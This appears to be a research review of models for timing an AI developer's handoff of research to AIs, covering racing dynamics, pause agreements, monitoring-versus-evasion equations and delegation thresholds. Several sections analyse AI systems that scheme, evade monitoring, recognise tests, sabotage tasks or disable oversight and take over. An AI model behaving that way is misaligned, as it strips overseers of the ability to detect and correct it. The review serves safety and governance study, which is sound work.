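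*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This is close to Tan's explanation, but in this model it leads to such a race only when there are enough firms.

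Extra resources always bring AGI forward, but when there are fewer firms than the critical number, they can also make it safer, because firms can put more into both speed and safety. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with two or three leaders. A firm can also gain by credibly committing to go slowly, since its competitors then have less reason to hurry. A private intention to be careful wouldn't have this effect, so a developer that wants more time before a handoff might let outsiders confirm that it won't hand off before its AIs pass certain tests.

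Labs' desire to win and their neglect of harm to others reinforce each other. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the two in a model where racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research. If each lab counts the full danger it creates but still competes for the prize, that share falls to 3.1% and the risk of catastrophe is 33%. If the labs stop competing for the prize but still ignore most of the danger to others, the share falls to 0.33% and the risk is 12%. In this scenario at least, ending competition for the prize lowers both figures more than making labs count the full danger.

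### Rivals who can watch and respond

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams choose once and can't react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms decide at every moment whether to stop for good. Pushing the technology further risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the monthly chance of disaster exceeds the percentage by which another month of progress would raise a firm's profits if its rival stood still. A firm can safely stop then because its rival will see that it has stopped and will no longer gain from continuing alone.

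If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, each may do best to keep going as long as the other does, and disaster is then certain. Faster detection rules this out but tempts each firm to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself. In one version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When the firms have little trust that their rival would stop, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is intermediate, they may either stop immediately or race forever, and somewhat faster detection can make things worse by encouraging each to wait for the other.

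Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow firms to pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full-speed development, and disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A unit of progress raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead, two cutoffs decide what is stable, in the sense that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone:

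(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Suppose a month of full-speed progress raises a firm's profits by 6% and lowers its rival's by 5%, and safety advances half as fast as full-speed development. Below a hazard of 0.5% a month, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5% and 3%, either racing or keeping pace with safety is stable. The firms prefer the slower pace, but neither can bring it about alone. Above 3%, racing is no longer stable. If safety advances 80% as fast, the cutoffs fall to 0.2% and 1.2%.

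A greater danger therefore favours restraint in this model, but has no effect on the rush in Tan's. When one side holds back in Tan's model, the other deploys, whereas here the other may slow down too, and both know that racing would put their own profits at risk. But if capability starts far ahead of safety, the leader may keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. In the example, a firm that can hide its progress for six months can gain a three-month lead before its rival reacts. Under the formulas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, with a hazard of 1% a month and a discount rate of 2% a month, a slow pace is stable only if progress stays hidden for less than about 13 months. At a hazard of 0.6% a month, the limit is under three months. Secrecy is a particular problem for handoffs, because they happen inside a company and may leave no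 public trace until much later. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

### Spending a lead or agreeing to pause

The estimates given earlier put the US four to eight months ahead of China, and the leading US companies rarely more than a few months apart. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also puts the front-runner's lead at a few months and finds it unclear who is in front. For a single company, the lead over its nearest domestic competitor matters most. The lead over China limits how long US companies can wait only if they slow down together.

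A lead postpones the danger from rivals. Suppose that in the first example the rival can't act for three months and afterwards acts at the usual rate of 6% a month. The developer should use all three months. If the rival would certainly cause a catastrophe by acting, the developer should hand off as soon as the three months end, at a risk of 22%. If the rival would have a 50% chance of success, the developer should keep checking until month 6.2, even though its lead is gone. These results ignore the time the developer's AIs need after the handoff. Including it would favour handing off earlier.

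Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares three ways to gain time. He finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use its own lead to pause, because this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is strong, that competitor might agree to pause too. But in a close race, the front-runner has hardly any lead to use.

A government moratorium can last longer, but it may last too long, and an exemption for national security could push the work into military projects. Bostrom thinks rules that allow deployment once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory, though the standards would be hard to write precisely enough. An international ban with effective verification could close the military loophole, but it might become permanent, and without tight enforcement, development would continue in secret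 or in the least cooperative countries.

He also describes a more limited agreement that would apply if the US and China were level. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors might confirm that the biggest data centres were idle. This could suit a developer preparing a handoff, which could keep testing an existing model while nobody trained a stronger one. But testing also needs a running data centre, so the inspectors would have to tell it apart from training.

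### What would make waiting worthwhile

A shared danger encourages restraint only if both sides recognise it. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both said they would prefer a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In the example from Tan's model, evidence of danger helps if it convinces each country that the other is less than 60% likely to deploy anyway. It hurts if it only makes each country more afraid of the other's AGI.

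Verification can supply some of that confidence. Tan expects it to work well while neither side is close to deploying, because each can then ignore the other and concentrate on safety. Near the end, verification could show the side that is behind that it is about to lose, and that side might rush to deploy an unsafe system first. *Racing to the Precipice* similarly finds that information can increase danger. Verification that continues after an agreement, so that each side can respond if the other breaks it, is more useful than a single check of who is ahead.

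Tan would therefore combine verification with sharing the prize. In month six of the example, the loser would have to receive about 48% of the value to close the suicide region. Tan also proposes a deposit that a country forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice each side's loss in a catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could pay that much, though a smaller deposit would still help.

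Sharing safety methods lowers d directly. If they cut the rival's risk from 50% to 20% in the first example, the developer can wait 10.8 months instead of 6.2, and the chance of a good outcome rises from 76% to 88%. As Binder warned, safer methods might also encourage the rival to act sooner. If the rival's rate of acting rises from 6% to 10% a month, the chance of a good outcome is still 85%, and even a rival that acted tomorrow would succeed 80% of the time. But a developer that sees no value in a rival's success would keep the methods to itself, because a faster rival would lower the developer's own chance of winning safely from 65% to 61%.

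## Models without a single handoff date

Most of the models so far find the best time for a single handoff. A company may never hand off its research all at once, because it can pass work to AIs one task at a time and check the results a little less each month. LessWrong's *Handoff*, a reference page from August 2026, lists seven ways handoffs vary, including how much harm the AIs could do, which decisions they make, how closely people examine those decisions and how easily people could reverse them. For example, a company might let AIs run all its research but have people handle its dealings with governments.

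These changes can happen at quite different times. *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives an example from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which AIs eventually take over the world. By about September 2027 the AIs can no longer be stopped, but for several more months executives and politicians argue about what to do and give orders that the AIs obey. Dating the handoff by who gives the orders would therefore put it months too late.

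Redwood Research expects partial deference, in which people still make the strategic choices, to be brief because human work would soon be too slow to compete. It hopes the first trusted AIs will be in a "Basin of Good Deference", meaning they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. If no such basin exists, people could still defer to AIs on other tasks, but not on making further deference safe.

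### Two competing pools of AI labour

In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a model of AI governability that has no handoff date. The model tracks the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI and divides it into cooperative and uncooperative work. Cooperative work tends to produce systems that support human oversight, uncooperative work tends to produce systems that resist it, and both kinds of system tend to pass on their disposition. The model classifies work task by task, so an AI that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools.

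People and cooperative AIs produce some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Leakage runs only one way, because mistakes rarely make a system more cooperative. Uncooperative work also leads to more uncooperative work, for example when a new model inherits its predecessor's training data. Developers counter this by finding and fixing misbehaviour.

Let q be the uncooperative share of AI labour, h the amount of human labour relative to AI labour, k the leakage rate, g how well uncooperative work reproduces compared with cooperative work, and f the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. New uncooperative work is then

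(1 − f) × [k(1 − q + h) + gq].

The first term in the square brackets is leakage from cooperative AIs and people, and the second is reproduction. Fixes remove a fraction f of both. Dividing the result by all new work gives the uncooperative share of new work, and q moves towards that share:

q′ = 1.75 × (uncooperative share of new work − q).

This equation measures time by the growth of AI labour, so a faster takeoff follows the same path in fewer months. The 1.75 reflects how quickly new systems replace old ones and doesn't affect the value q settles at.

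The fraction f depends on how monitoring, M, compares with evasion, E. Developers observe M/(M + E) of all misbehaviour. EleutherAI's central estimate is that they have fixed about 56% of what they observe. People and cooperative AIs add to M. E grows as AI systems become more numerous and complex, even if none of them is hiding anything, and it grows faster if uncooperative AIs work on evasion.

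### Why uncooperative work settles near 25%

EleutherAI estimates that developers observe misbehaviour in about 2.5% of AI work and miss it in another 2.5%, so q starts at 5%. It sets leakage at 6.2% and assumes that both pools reproduce equally well and that uncooperative labour is twice as productive at evasion as cooperative labour is at monitoring. With these numbers, q rises to about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary.

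The equations show why q stops there. By that point there is so much AI labour that human labour has little effect. Developers observe about 34% of misbehaviour and have fixed 19% of all misbehaviour. Leakage contributes 0.062 × 0.75, or 0.047, and reproduction contributes 0.25, so new uncooperative work is 0.81 × 0.297, or 0.24. Some fixes destroy the work they catch, which brings all new work to 0.96, so q is 0.24/0.96, or 25%.

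Any one of the following changes would bring q down to about 10%.

| What changes | Central estimate | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 6.2% | About 3% |
| Reproduction of uncooperative work, relative to cooperative work | Equal | About 30% weaker |
| Monitoring effort | Today's share of AI development | About three times as much |
| Time to halve a known kind of misbehaviour | Four months | About three weeks |

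Even almost instant fixes would leave q at about 8%, because developers can fix only what they have found. Combining the two kinds of effort works better, since doubling both monitoring and the speed of fixing would also bring q to about 8% under the same equations. Deliberate evasion matters less than one might expect, as q would still settle at about 18% if uncooperative AIs never tried to hide.

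The initial value of q has no lasting effect in the central case. If a developer cleaned up its current models before a handoff but left leakage and monitoring unchanged, q would climb back to 25%. This conflicts with Redwood Research's hope that a good enough start will sustain itself. The model can't resolve the disagreement because it holds leakage constant, and AIs in a Basin of Good Deference would presumably find ways to reduce leakage. Still, the result gives a developer reason to spend verification time on methods that will also work on later models.

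EleutherAI concludes that no discrete handoff decides whether people keep control, and that nothing special happens when AI labour overtakes human labour. It acknowledges that this is partly because the equations are smooth and their parameters constant. The equations also contain no decision to stop checking the AIs' work. If ending human checks halved the monitoring effort, the handoff would matter a great deal, because the equations would then have no equilibrium short of complete dominance by uncooperative AI.

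### How fast failures unfold

In the central case, AI labour doubles every five months and AI currently speeds up developers by 20%, so AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year. The uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years later, when there is ten times as much AI labour as human labour, and takes more than five years to pass 20%. If the speedup is already 50%, as Anthropic's staff report, AI labour would overtake human labour in about five months.

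EleutherAI also ran the model with many combinations of parameters. Only 35% of the runs stayed below the 10% line. Most failures were faster than the central case. Among runs that ended above 20%, half had passed 20% within about 1.4 years of AI labour overtaking human labour, and a quarter had done so within five months.

A sudden failure may be easier to notice than a gradual one. In *AI 2027*, AI starts actively working against its developers from one generation to the next. When EleutherAI reproduces this with a jump in leakage to 90%, observed misbehaviour rises sharply, because the new systems need time to develop ways of hiding. A gradual rise to the same level produces hardly any visible sign. But the warning depends on AIs having to develop their methods of evasion, so a model that can already recognise tests when it finishes training might give no warning.

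At 90% leakage, developers who noticed the problem would still need to make monitoring and fixing 30 times as productive just to hold the uncooperative share to slightly above 10%.

### Safe and unsafe paths that look alike

A developer can't see q, only the misbehaviour it observes. EleutherAI's simple test is whether observed misbehaviour is above today's level when AI labour equals human labour. Of the runs where it is, 29% end safely, compared with 60% of the others. The test separates the runs better when AI labour is five times human labour, with 22% and 79% ending safely, respectively.

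Waiting for the better reading means relying on AIs for longer before knowing whether they are safe. The test is also so strict that a developer that required a pass would often hold back unnecessarily. The percentages imply that only about a third of the safe runs pass at the earlier date and about half at the later one.

A pass can't guarantee safety either, because every safe path has an unsafe counterpart whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the safe path's indefinitely. Evidence of misbehaviour can be more conclusive. If developers observe misbehaviour in 20% of AI work, the true share must be above 10%. By the time AI labour matches human labour, about a third of the runs are more than one percentage point away from every safe path.

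### What newer audits find in older models

The model predicts that auditors will find more misbehaviour if they examine the same AI again with better methods, because the AI's ability to evade monitoring has not improved. EleutherAI checked this against the reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models. In these reports, Anthropic uses successive versions of Petri, an automated auditing tool, to score several older models for misaligned behaviour. The same model's scores tend to rise from one report to the next.

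This supports the prediction only modestly. The AI judges that assign the scores changed along with the tool, and a stricter judge would raise scores even if it found nothing new. Almost any theory in which audits improve would also predict the rise.

The scores may eventually level off, which would be more useful. If an audit at release finds misbehaviour in 2.5% of a model's tasks and later audits of the same tasks level off at 5%, the first audit probably caught about half of it. EleutherAI therefore recommends that developers preserve old models, auditing tools and records of the models' work. It also suggests using older, better-understood systems for AI development instead of the newest ones. For a handoff, a developer could trust a model only after new audits had stopped finding new problems, though a developer with a short lead might not have time.

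### How far to trust the 25%

The 25% share is alarmingly high, but the model is also less reliable at high shares. EleutherAI built it for a world in which cooperative AIs far outnumber uncooperative ones and considers it less informative above 10%. If there were many uncooperative AIs, they might attack cooperative work directly, or developers might move resources into safety, and the model includes neither response. The 25% is also not a probability of catastrophe, so it can't replace p, the risk at handoff, in the earlier models.

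The result also depends heavily on the assumption that all observed misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI doesn't think this is true today but expects it to become more accurate. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces, the uncooperative share settles at about 1.5%. The starting figure of 2.5% is also uncertain. It is based on tests in which Google DeepMind's models sabotaged 2–3% of simulated tasks, and that rate fell to fractions of a percent in more natural scenarios.

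Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It assumes constant rates of leakage and reproduction, but an uncooperative AI might occasionally find an unusually good way to spread. When EleutherAI let both rates fluctuate, the proportion of safe runs fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large and extreme the fluctuations were.

### How much misalignment a developer can accept

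EleutherAI's model describes how well oversight keeps up, but not which tasks to give the AIs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* addresses that choice by weighing an AI's alignment against its accuracy and reach, meaning the range of problems and actions available to it. A person might sensibly delegate to an AI with somewhat different values if the AI knows more or can do more than they can.

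This doesn't extend to delegating everything, which requires total trust even if the AI shares the person's values. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. Whenever the person strictly prefers one action to another after learning what the AI believes and wants, the AI must have the same strict preference.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* proves this by showing that any disagreement leads to some decision the person should not delegate. Suppose the person would prefer action A to action B in some situation, but the AI would choose B. If these are the only options and they have the same result in every other situation, delegating the decision can only hurt. The proof assumes that the set of possible decisions is rich enough to include this one. A developer that delegates a narrow set of tasks may never face it and can therefore tolerate more disagreement.

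Delegating to a misaligned agent can be worthwhile if the agent can reach more options. Suppose Alice is equally likely to face any of three boxes, and she can open the box or leave it closed. The first is worth 2 on average, the second 0 and the third −1.67, so she leaves the third closed and expects (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.67. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also reach two more boxes, worth 2.5 and 5, so he expects (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5, or 1.9. Alice should delegate to Bob even if he keeps up to 1.23 for himself.

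Reach also increases the harm a misaligned agent can do. In the example, suppose there is a chance that Bob is secretly hostile and will make Alice lose 100. She should then delegate only if that chance is below 1.2%. If she can limit his access so that she could lose only 10, the threshold rises to about 10%. Even if this also put the best box out of his reach, the threshold would be about 4%. Restricting what AIs can do may therefore be a better use of a developer's time than trying to lower the probability of scheming from 4% to 1%.

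Alice could also learn by delegating repeatedly and comparing the results. In the paper's simulations, she usually finds the better choice this way if payoffs don't vary much, but the paper warns that trial and error works less well as the stakes rise. It also assumes that people and AIs maximise expected value, which neither does reliably.

### Why a planned handoff may be safer

These results seem to favour a gradual handoff, in which a developer starts with narrow tasks and adds more as its trust grows. In the *AI 2040* roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen accept that responsibility may drift to AIs this way, but they think a deliberate handoff would be safer. They recommend that a company watch for when it crosses the roadmap's capability thresholds and deliberately give AIs authority if that is better than the alternatives.

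The roadmap doesn't estimate how much risk planning would remove, but an invented example shows one way drifting could go wrong. Suppose a developer considers ten tasks for its AIs. Delegating each one gains 1 if the AIs are trustworthy and loses 9 if they are scheming, so it is worthwhile if the chance of scheming is below 10%. At a 5% chance, the developer would approve each task on its own. But a schemer with control of all ten might disable the monitoring and take over, causing a loss of 990 instead of 90. The developer should then delegate all ten only if the chance of scheming is below 1%.

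Ten decisions to hand over a task could therefore each be sensible but have a very bad combined result. Under a planned handoff, someone is responsible for assessing what the AIs could do with all their tasks combined. The developer could still hand over several tasks on different dates, stop before the combination became dangerous, and require much stronger evidence for the next one.

EleutherAI warns against aiming only to reach the handoff "in good shape", because oversight has to keep working as AI changes. Greenblatt and Larsen would probably agree that the work does not end at the handoff, since they expect the AIs to face a difficult situation afterwards. A good plan would also specify who keeps looking for misbehaviour after the handoff and what they can do when they find it.

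### When to extend delegation and when to withdraw it

For a gradual handoff, a stopping rule has to determine which tasks to delegate next and when to take them back. Delegating a task and taking it back need different thresholds, because switching in either direction loses some value.

Suppose a task has ten months left, and each month of delegation is worth 1 if the AI is trustworthy and −4 if it isn't. If p is the probability that it isn't, the expected gain is 1 − 5p a month. If setting up the delegation reduces the total value by 2, the developer should begin only when 10(1 − 5p) is more than 2, which means p is below 16%. If taking the work back also reduces the total value by 2, the developer should do so only when p rises above 24%. Between these levels, the developer should keep the current arrangement. This calculation ignores the possibility of learning more later, which would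 favour waiting before a step that is hard to reverse.

The cost of taking work back is likely to grow. People who only review an AI's proposals get little practice doing the work themselves, and their reviews may still sound competent after they can no longer replace the AI. If the cost rises from 2 to 10, the developer in the example should keep delegating until p reaches 40%, tolerating a much less trustworthy AI only because people could not easily take over the task. Having people carry out some of the research from start to finish would slow the work down, but it would keep the cost of taking work back low.

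Observed misbehaviour is a better guide to when to withdraw tasks from AIs than to when to add them. A sharp rise in misbehaviour is a good reason to take tasks back, especially those that would let the AIs weaken the monitoring. A low rate can occur on an unsafe path as well as a safe one, so a developer needs other evidence before adding a task, such as a high detection rate in models with deliberately planted goals. The developer also needs to take tasks back before the AIs are able to resist, because a rule for withdrawing them is of little use after that.

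## Which assumptions move the recommended date

The models described so far recommend waits of anywhere from zero to decades. They differ mainly in which losses from waiting they include and what they assume the developer can learn. The racing models and EleutherAI's model don't recommend a date, so the table gives their prediction or advice instead.

| Model | What it maximises | What makes waiting costly | What the developer learns | What people can undo | Recommendation | What would reverse it |
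|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Chance of a good future | Steady outside hazard | Nothing | Nothing | Act when risk falls to λ/(λ + r) | A temporary spike in the hazard |
| Redwood Research and the *AI 2040* roadmap | Chance of avoiding both scheming and outside disasters | Less time for the AIs to work | Whether the AIs seem to be scheming | Little, after full deference | Stop training at the minimum capability, check, then hand off | Cheap, reliable oversight |
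| *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, basic model | Years of life for people now alive | Deaths before launch | Nothing | Nothing | Launch even at a fairly high risk | Concern for future generations |
| The same paper, with tests | The same, with discounting and risk aversion | Deaths and delayed benefits | Test results | Nothing after launch | Pause once the system exists, for as long as tests suggest | Tests that dangerous systems pass |
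| Gan | Nothing; it looks for policies that meet a risk limit and a deadline | Danger from current models, and the deadline | Safety methods, but not how productive the research is | Nothing | Learn first, then develop | Early knowledge that stops helping |
| Arrow and Fisher; Henry | Expected value | Benefits lost meanwhile | What each choice is worth | Waiting, but not acting | Wait more often than averages suggest | Delay that also destroys options |
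| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Society's guaranteed result | Gains lost meanwhile | Evidence of harm | Nothing | Cap the technology and move the cap with the evidence | A firm more cautious than society |
| Tan | Each country's payoff | The other country deploys first | Nothing | Nothing | Predicts a rush, even at an expected loss | A shared prize, or hope that the other holds back |
| Fudenberg and Koh, with pauses | Each firm's profits | The rival gains ground | Whether the rival has slowed | Pauses, but not disasters | Predicts restraint if the danger is high | Secrecy |
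| EleutherAI | Nothing; it tracks uncooperative AI work | No date to delay | Observed misbehaviour | Some misbehaviour, through fixes | Keep improving oversight | Misbehaviour that rarely spreads |

Some of these models are more alike than their recommendations suggest. Bostrom and Gan both use a version of Binder's condition for waiting, but Bostrom gets waits of years because the main loss from waiting is ordinary deaths, which accumulate slowly. A developer with a rival close behind could apply the same condition and get a wait of weeks.

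### Changing one assumption at a time

The base case is the earlier handoff example, in which the risk at handoff starts at 40%, verification lowers it at a rate of 20% a month, and the outside hazard is 3% a month. The best wait is 5.6 months. The next table changes one assumption at a time, and its last column gives the chance of success for a developer that doesn't notice the change and still waits 5.6 months. All the figures are illustrative. The table leaves out ordinary discounting, which changes the best handoff date by only days.

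| Change to the base case | Best wait | Risk at handoff | Chance of success | Chance of success after 5.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 months | 13% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Starting risk of 80% | 9.1 months | 13% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| Starting risk of 20% | 2.1 months | 13% | 81.6% | 79.0% |
| Outside hazard of 6% a month | 2.8 months | 23% | 65.2% | 62.1% |
| Outside hazard of 1.5% a month | 8.7 months | 7% | 81.6% | 79.9% |
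| Outside hazard that doubles every 3.6 months | 3.1 months | 21% | 69.1% | 64.3% |
| Risk that never falls below 10% | 4.7 months | 22% | 68.0% | 67.8% |
| 12-month lead, with AI work still to do | 4.3 months | 17% | 71.5% | 70.5% |
| 6-month lead, with AI work still to do | 1.4 months | 30% | 60.2% | 13.2% |

Doubling the starting risk delays the recommended handoff by about 3.5 months, the time verification takes to halve the risk. The acceptable risk at handoff stays at 13%, as Binder's rule implies, so two researchers who disagree about a system's current risk can still agree on how low that risk must be at handoff. If people could reverse half of all bad handoffs without loss, the starting risk would effectively be 20%, and the developer should hand off after 2.1 months.

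Doubling the outside hazard to 6% a month halves the best wait and raises the acceptable risk from 13% to 23%. Estimates of how dangerous rivals are therefore affect how much risk the developer may take with its own AIs, as well as the recommended date.

In the row with a 10% floor, the floor represents dangers that verification can't remove, such as schemers that no test will catch. The risk is then 0.10 + 0.30·e^(−0.2t), so it can fall by at most 30 of the original 40 percentage points. This shortens the best wait by about a month. If the floor were 31% or higher, waiting wouldn't be worthwhile.

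In the last two rows, the AIs must finish their work before a rival catches up. They finish at a rate of 50% a month after the handoff, or in two months on average. A 12-month lead leaves enough time for both checking and AI work, so the best date moves by only about a month. With a six-month lead, a developer that waits 5.6 months leaves its AIs 12 days, and its chance of success drops to 13%, by far the largest loss from any mistake in the table.

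### When the danger grows with capability

The doubling time of 3.6 months refers to the time horizons of AI agents. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025.

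A model that can complete tasks twice as long may be only slightly more dangerous, or it may have become able to evade oversight for the first time, so the time horizon does not measure danger. The table row assumes that the outside hazard doubles whenever the time horizon does. On that assumption, the hazard reaches about 5.5% a month by the best date, and the developer hands off two and a half months earlier than in the base case because the later months of waiting are more dangerous.

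Uncertainty about the link between capability and danger affects the recommended date more than errors in METR's trend do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the time horizons were less reliable. In the example, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the best handoff date by about four days. If the hazard doubled every seven months instead, the best wait would be about four months.

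The trend may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measurements with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If the danger from rival projects depends on how well AI does real research, a hazard based on METR's trend could grow too quickly. But some dangers, such as cyberattacks, may depend more on the self-contained tasks that benchmarks measure well.

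Better AI could speed up verification too. Suppose r starts at 20% a month and also doubles every 3.6 months. The ratio of r to λ then stays constant, so the acceptable risk is 13% again. The developer reaches it after 3.8 months, with a 73.5% chance of success, as in the base case. In this scenario, faster AI progress brings the handoff forward without making it riskier. Faster progress justifies accepting more risk only if the danger grows faster than safety work improves. That is plausible if, as Redwood Research expects, people remain the bottleneck in checking the AIs.

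### The cost of choosing the wrong date

In the base case, the best date depends heavily on the inputs, but missing it by a few months makes little difference. The chance of success is 73.5% at the best date, 70.9% after half the wait and 68.4% after double the wait. With no wait at all, it is 60%. Near the best date, being off by ε months lowers the chance of success by a fraction of roughly

½ × λ(λ + r) × ε².

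A one-month error in the handoff date loses about a quarter of a percentage point, and a two-month error loses about one point. A developer therefore has little reason to argue over whether to hand off in month five or month six.

This tolerance depends on the hazard staying constant. If the hazard doubles every 3.6 months, the chance of success is 69.1% at the best date, 67.0% after half that wait and 61.7% after twice that wait. A handoff in month nine succeeds 45% of the time, compared with 71% in the base case. With a rapidly growing hazard or a short lead, handing off late is worse than handing off equally early.

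But handing off earlier isn't always better. If the starting risk is 80%, a developer that hands off after 2.8 months succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 66% at the best date. A developer unsure whether to err early or late should ask whether it is more likely to have underestimated the danger from its own system or the danger from outside.

### What it is worth to learn how fast safety work helps

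Suppose the developer doesn't know r, and verification is equally likely to lower the risk at 5% or 40% a month. If the developer knew the rate, it would wait 1.3 months in the slow case and 4.4 in the fast case. If it must fix a date in advance, the best wait is about 4 months, with a 70.6% chance of success. This is close to the best wait for the fast case because a few extra months do little harm in the slow one. Using the average rate of 22.5% in the formula would give 5.4 months, which is too long because most of the benefit in the fast case comes early.

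Learning the true rate by month 1.3 would raise the average chance of success to 70.9%, a gain of only 0.3 percentage points. The developer would also need to measure the risk precisely. After one month, it would be 38% in the slow case and 27% in the fast one, and no existing test can reliably tell these apart.

Knowing the rate is worth more if safety work might not help at all. If the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 40% a month, the best fixed wait is 3.2 months, which succeeds 67.6% of the time. A developer who knew the rate from the start would succeed 70.8% of the time, because they would hand off immediately if it were 0%.

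The gain is even larger if the developer can use the result to change more than its handoff date. Suppose again that r is either 5% or 40%, and that evidence of slow progress would persuade rivals to accept an agreement after one month. If the agreement cut the outside hazard from 3% a month to 0.5%, the developer in the slow case could keep checking for about two and a half years and succeed 76% of the time, instead of 60%. Averaged over both cases, its chance of success would be 79%. A developer that measures r only to adjust its own schedule would miss most of this benefit, so the developer should also decide in advance whom to tell if progress is slow.

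### Whether such models should guide the decision

The strongest reason to distrust these models is that nobody has measured their inputs. Suppose two developers both assume that risk falls at a rate of 15% a month. One is eager to hand off and chooses a starting risk of 30% and an outside hazard of 5% a month, which makes its best wait 1.2 months. The other is more cautious and chooses 60% and 1.5%, which makes its best wait 12.6 months. None of these figures is obviously unreasonable, so a company under pressure could adjust them until they supported what it already wanted to do.

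Similar doubts apply to the early-handoff diagram. Its author warns that conclusions from such a model require many claims to be true at once, depend on unknown parameters and may miss crucial dynamics. It may be better to follow robust rules, such as favouring transparency and refusing actions that one expects to directly cause catastrophic harm. The author still guesses that the arguments for an early handoff are broadly correct, but says the diagram adds no rigour to them.

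*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models the date as something a decision-maker can choose, but Bostrom cautions that nobody fully controls it and that attempts to change it can backfire. People may decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Computing power and better algorithms can also accumulate during a pause, making progress more explosive when it resumes. Bostrom expects decision-makers to keep revising their policies as they learn more. If a company postpones a handoff and its staff see nothing go wrong, they could likewise resist a second delay that would help.

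Greenblatt is also unsure about important parts of the argument in Redwood Research's essay. He is fairly confident that something like a Basin of Good Deference exists, but not that developers can easily reach it. He doubts that anyone can accurately estimate the best capability level for a handoff, either now or when the company has to choose. Partly for this reason, he treats a handoff near the minimum capability as a strong default. This is close to a robust rule, although he reached it by comparing risks.

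But a company that rejects the models still has to judge the same risks. Greenblatt notes that it must at least decide whether deferring to its AIs is better than the alternatives. Any choice of date also implies assumptions about the models' inputs. In the base case, handing off today is best only if the outside hazard is above 13% a month. A rule against handing off while the risk is above 1% gives the best date only if the hazard is about 0.2% a month. At the assumed 3% a month, the rule would mean waiting more than 18 months, with a 57% chance of success, which is worse than handing off today.

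A monthly risk limit that sounds strict can still allow a high total risk. Gan calculates that the limit in the main scenario, combined with the deadline, guarantees only that total risk stays below about 77%. The simulated policies carry much less total risk, but a regulator wouldn't know that from the limit alone.

This reply is effective against rules that people justify by their results. It is weaker against Häggström's objection about consent, since someone could accept every number in the base case and still object to the handoff on that ground. Even someone who cares only about results might prefer a fixed rule if they expect the company to distort its estimates under pressure.

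Models can help with choosing such a rule by showing how each candidate performs under different assumptions. Gan compares several policies under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. An early pause that moves computing power into safety research lowers it by 21 to 68 points. The effect of a cap on monthly risk ranges from a 24-point increase in total risk to a 74-point decrease. A regulator that distrusts every estimate of safety productivity therefore has some reason to prefer minimum shares or an early pause.

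The same approach can help the eager and cautious developers. If the cautious one's figures are right, waiting 1.2 months succeeds 49% of the time, compared with 75% at the best date. If the eager one's figures are right, waiting 12.6 months succeeds 51% of the time, compared with 71% at the best date. Waiting 5.6 months succeeds 68% of the time under the cautious figures and 66% under the eager ones. Both could accept that date without settling their disagreement, since neither would expect to lose more than about seven percentage points. But the compromise depends on the range of figures they consider, and an eager developer could shift it by proposing more extreme ones. A company could make this harder by asking outsiders to set the range before it has a system ready to take over.
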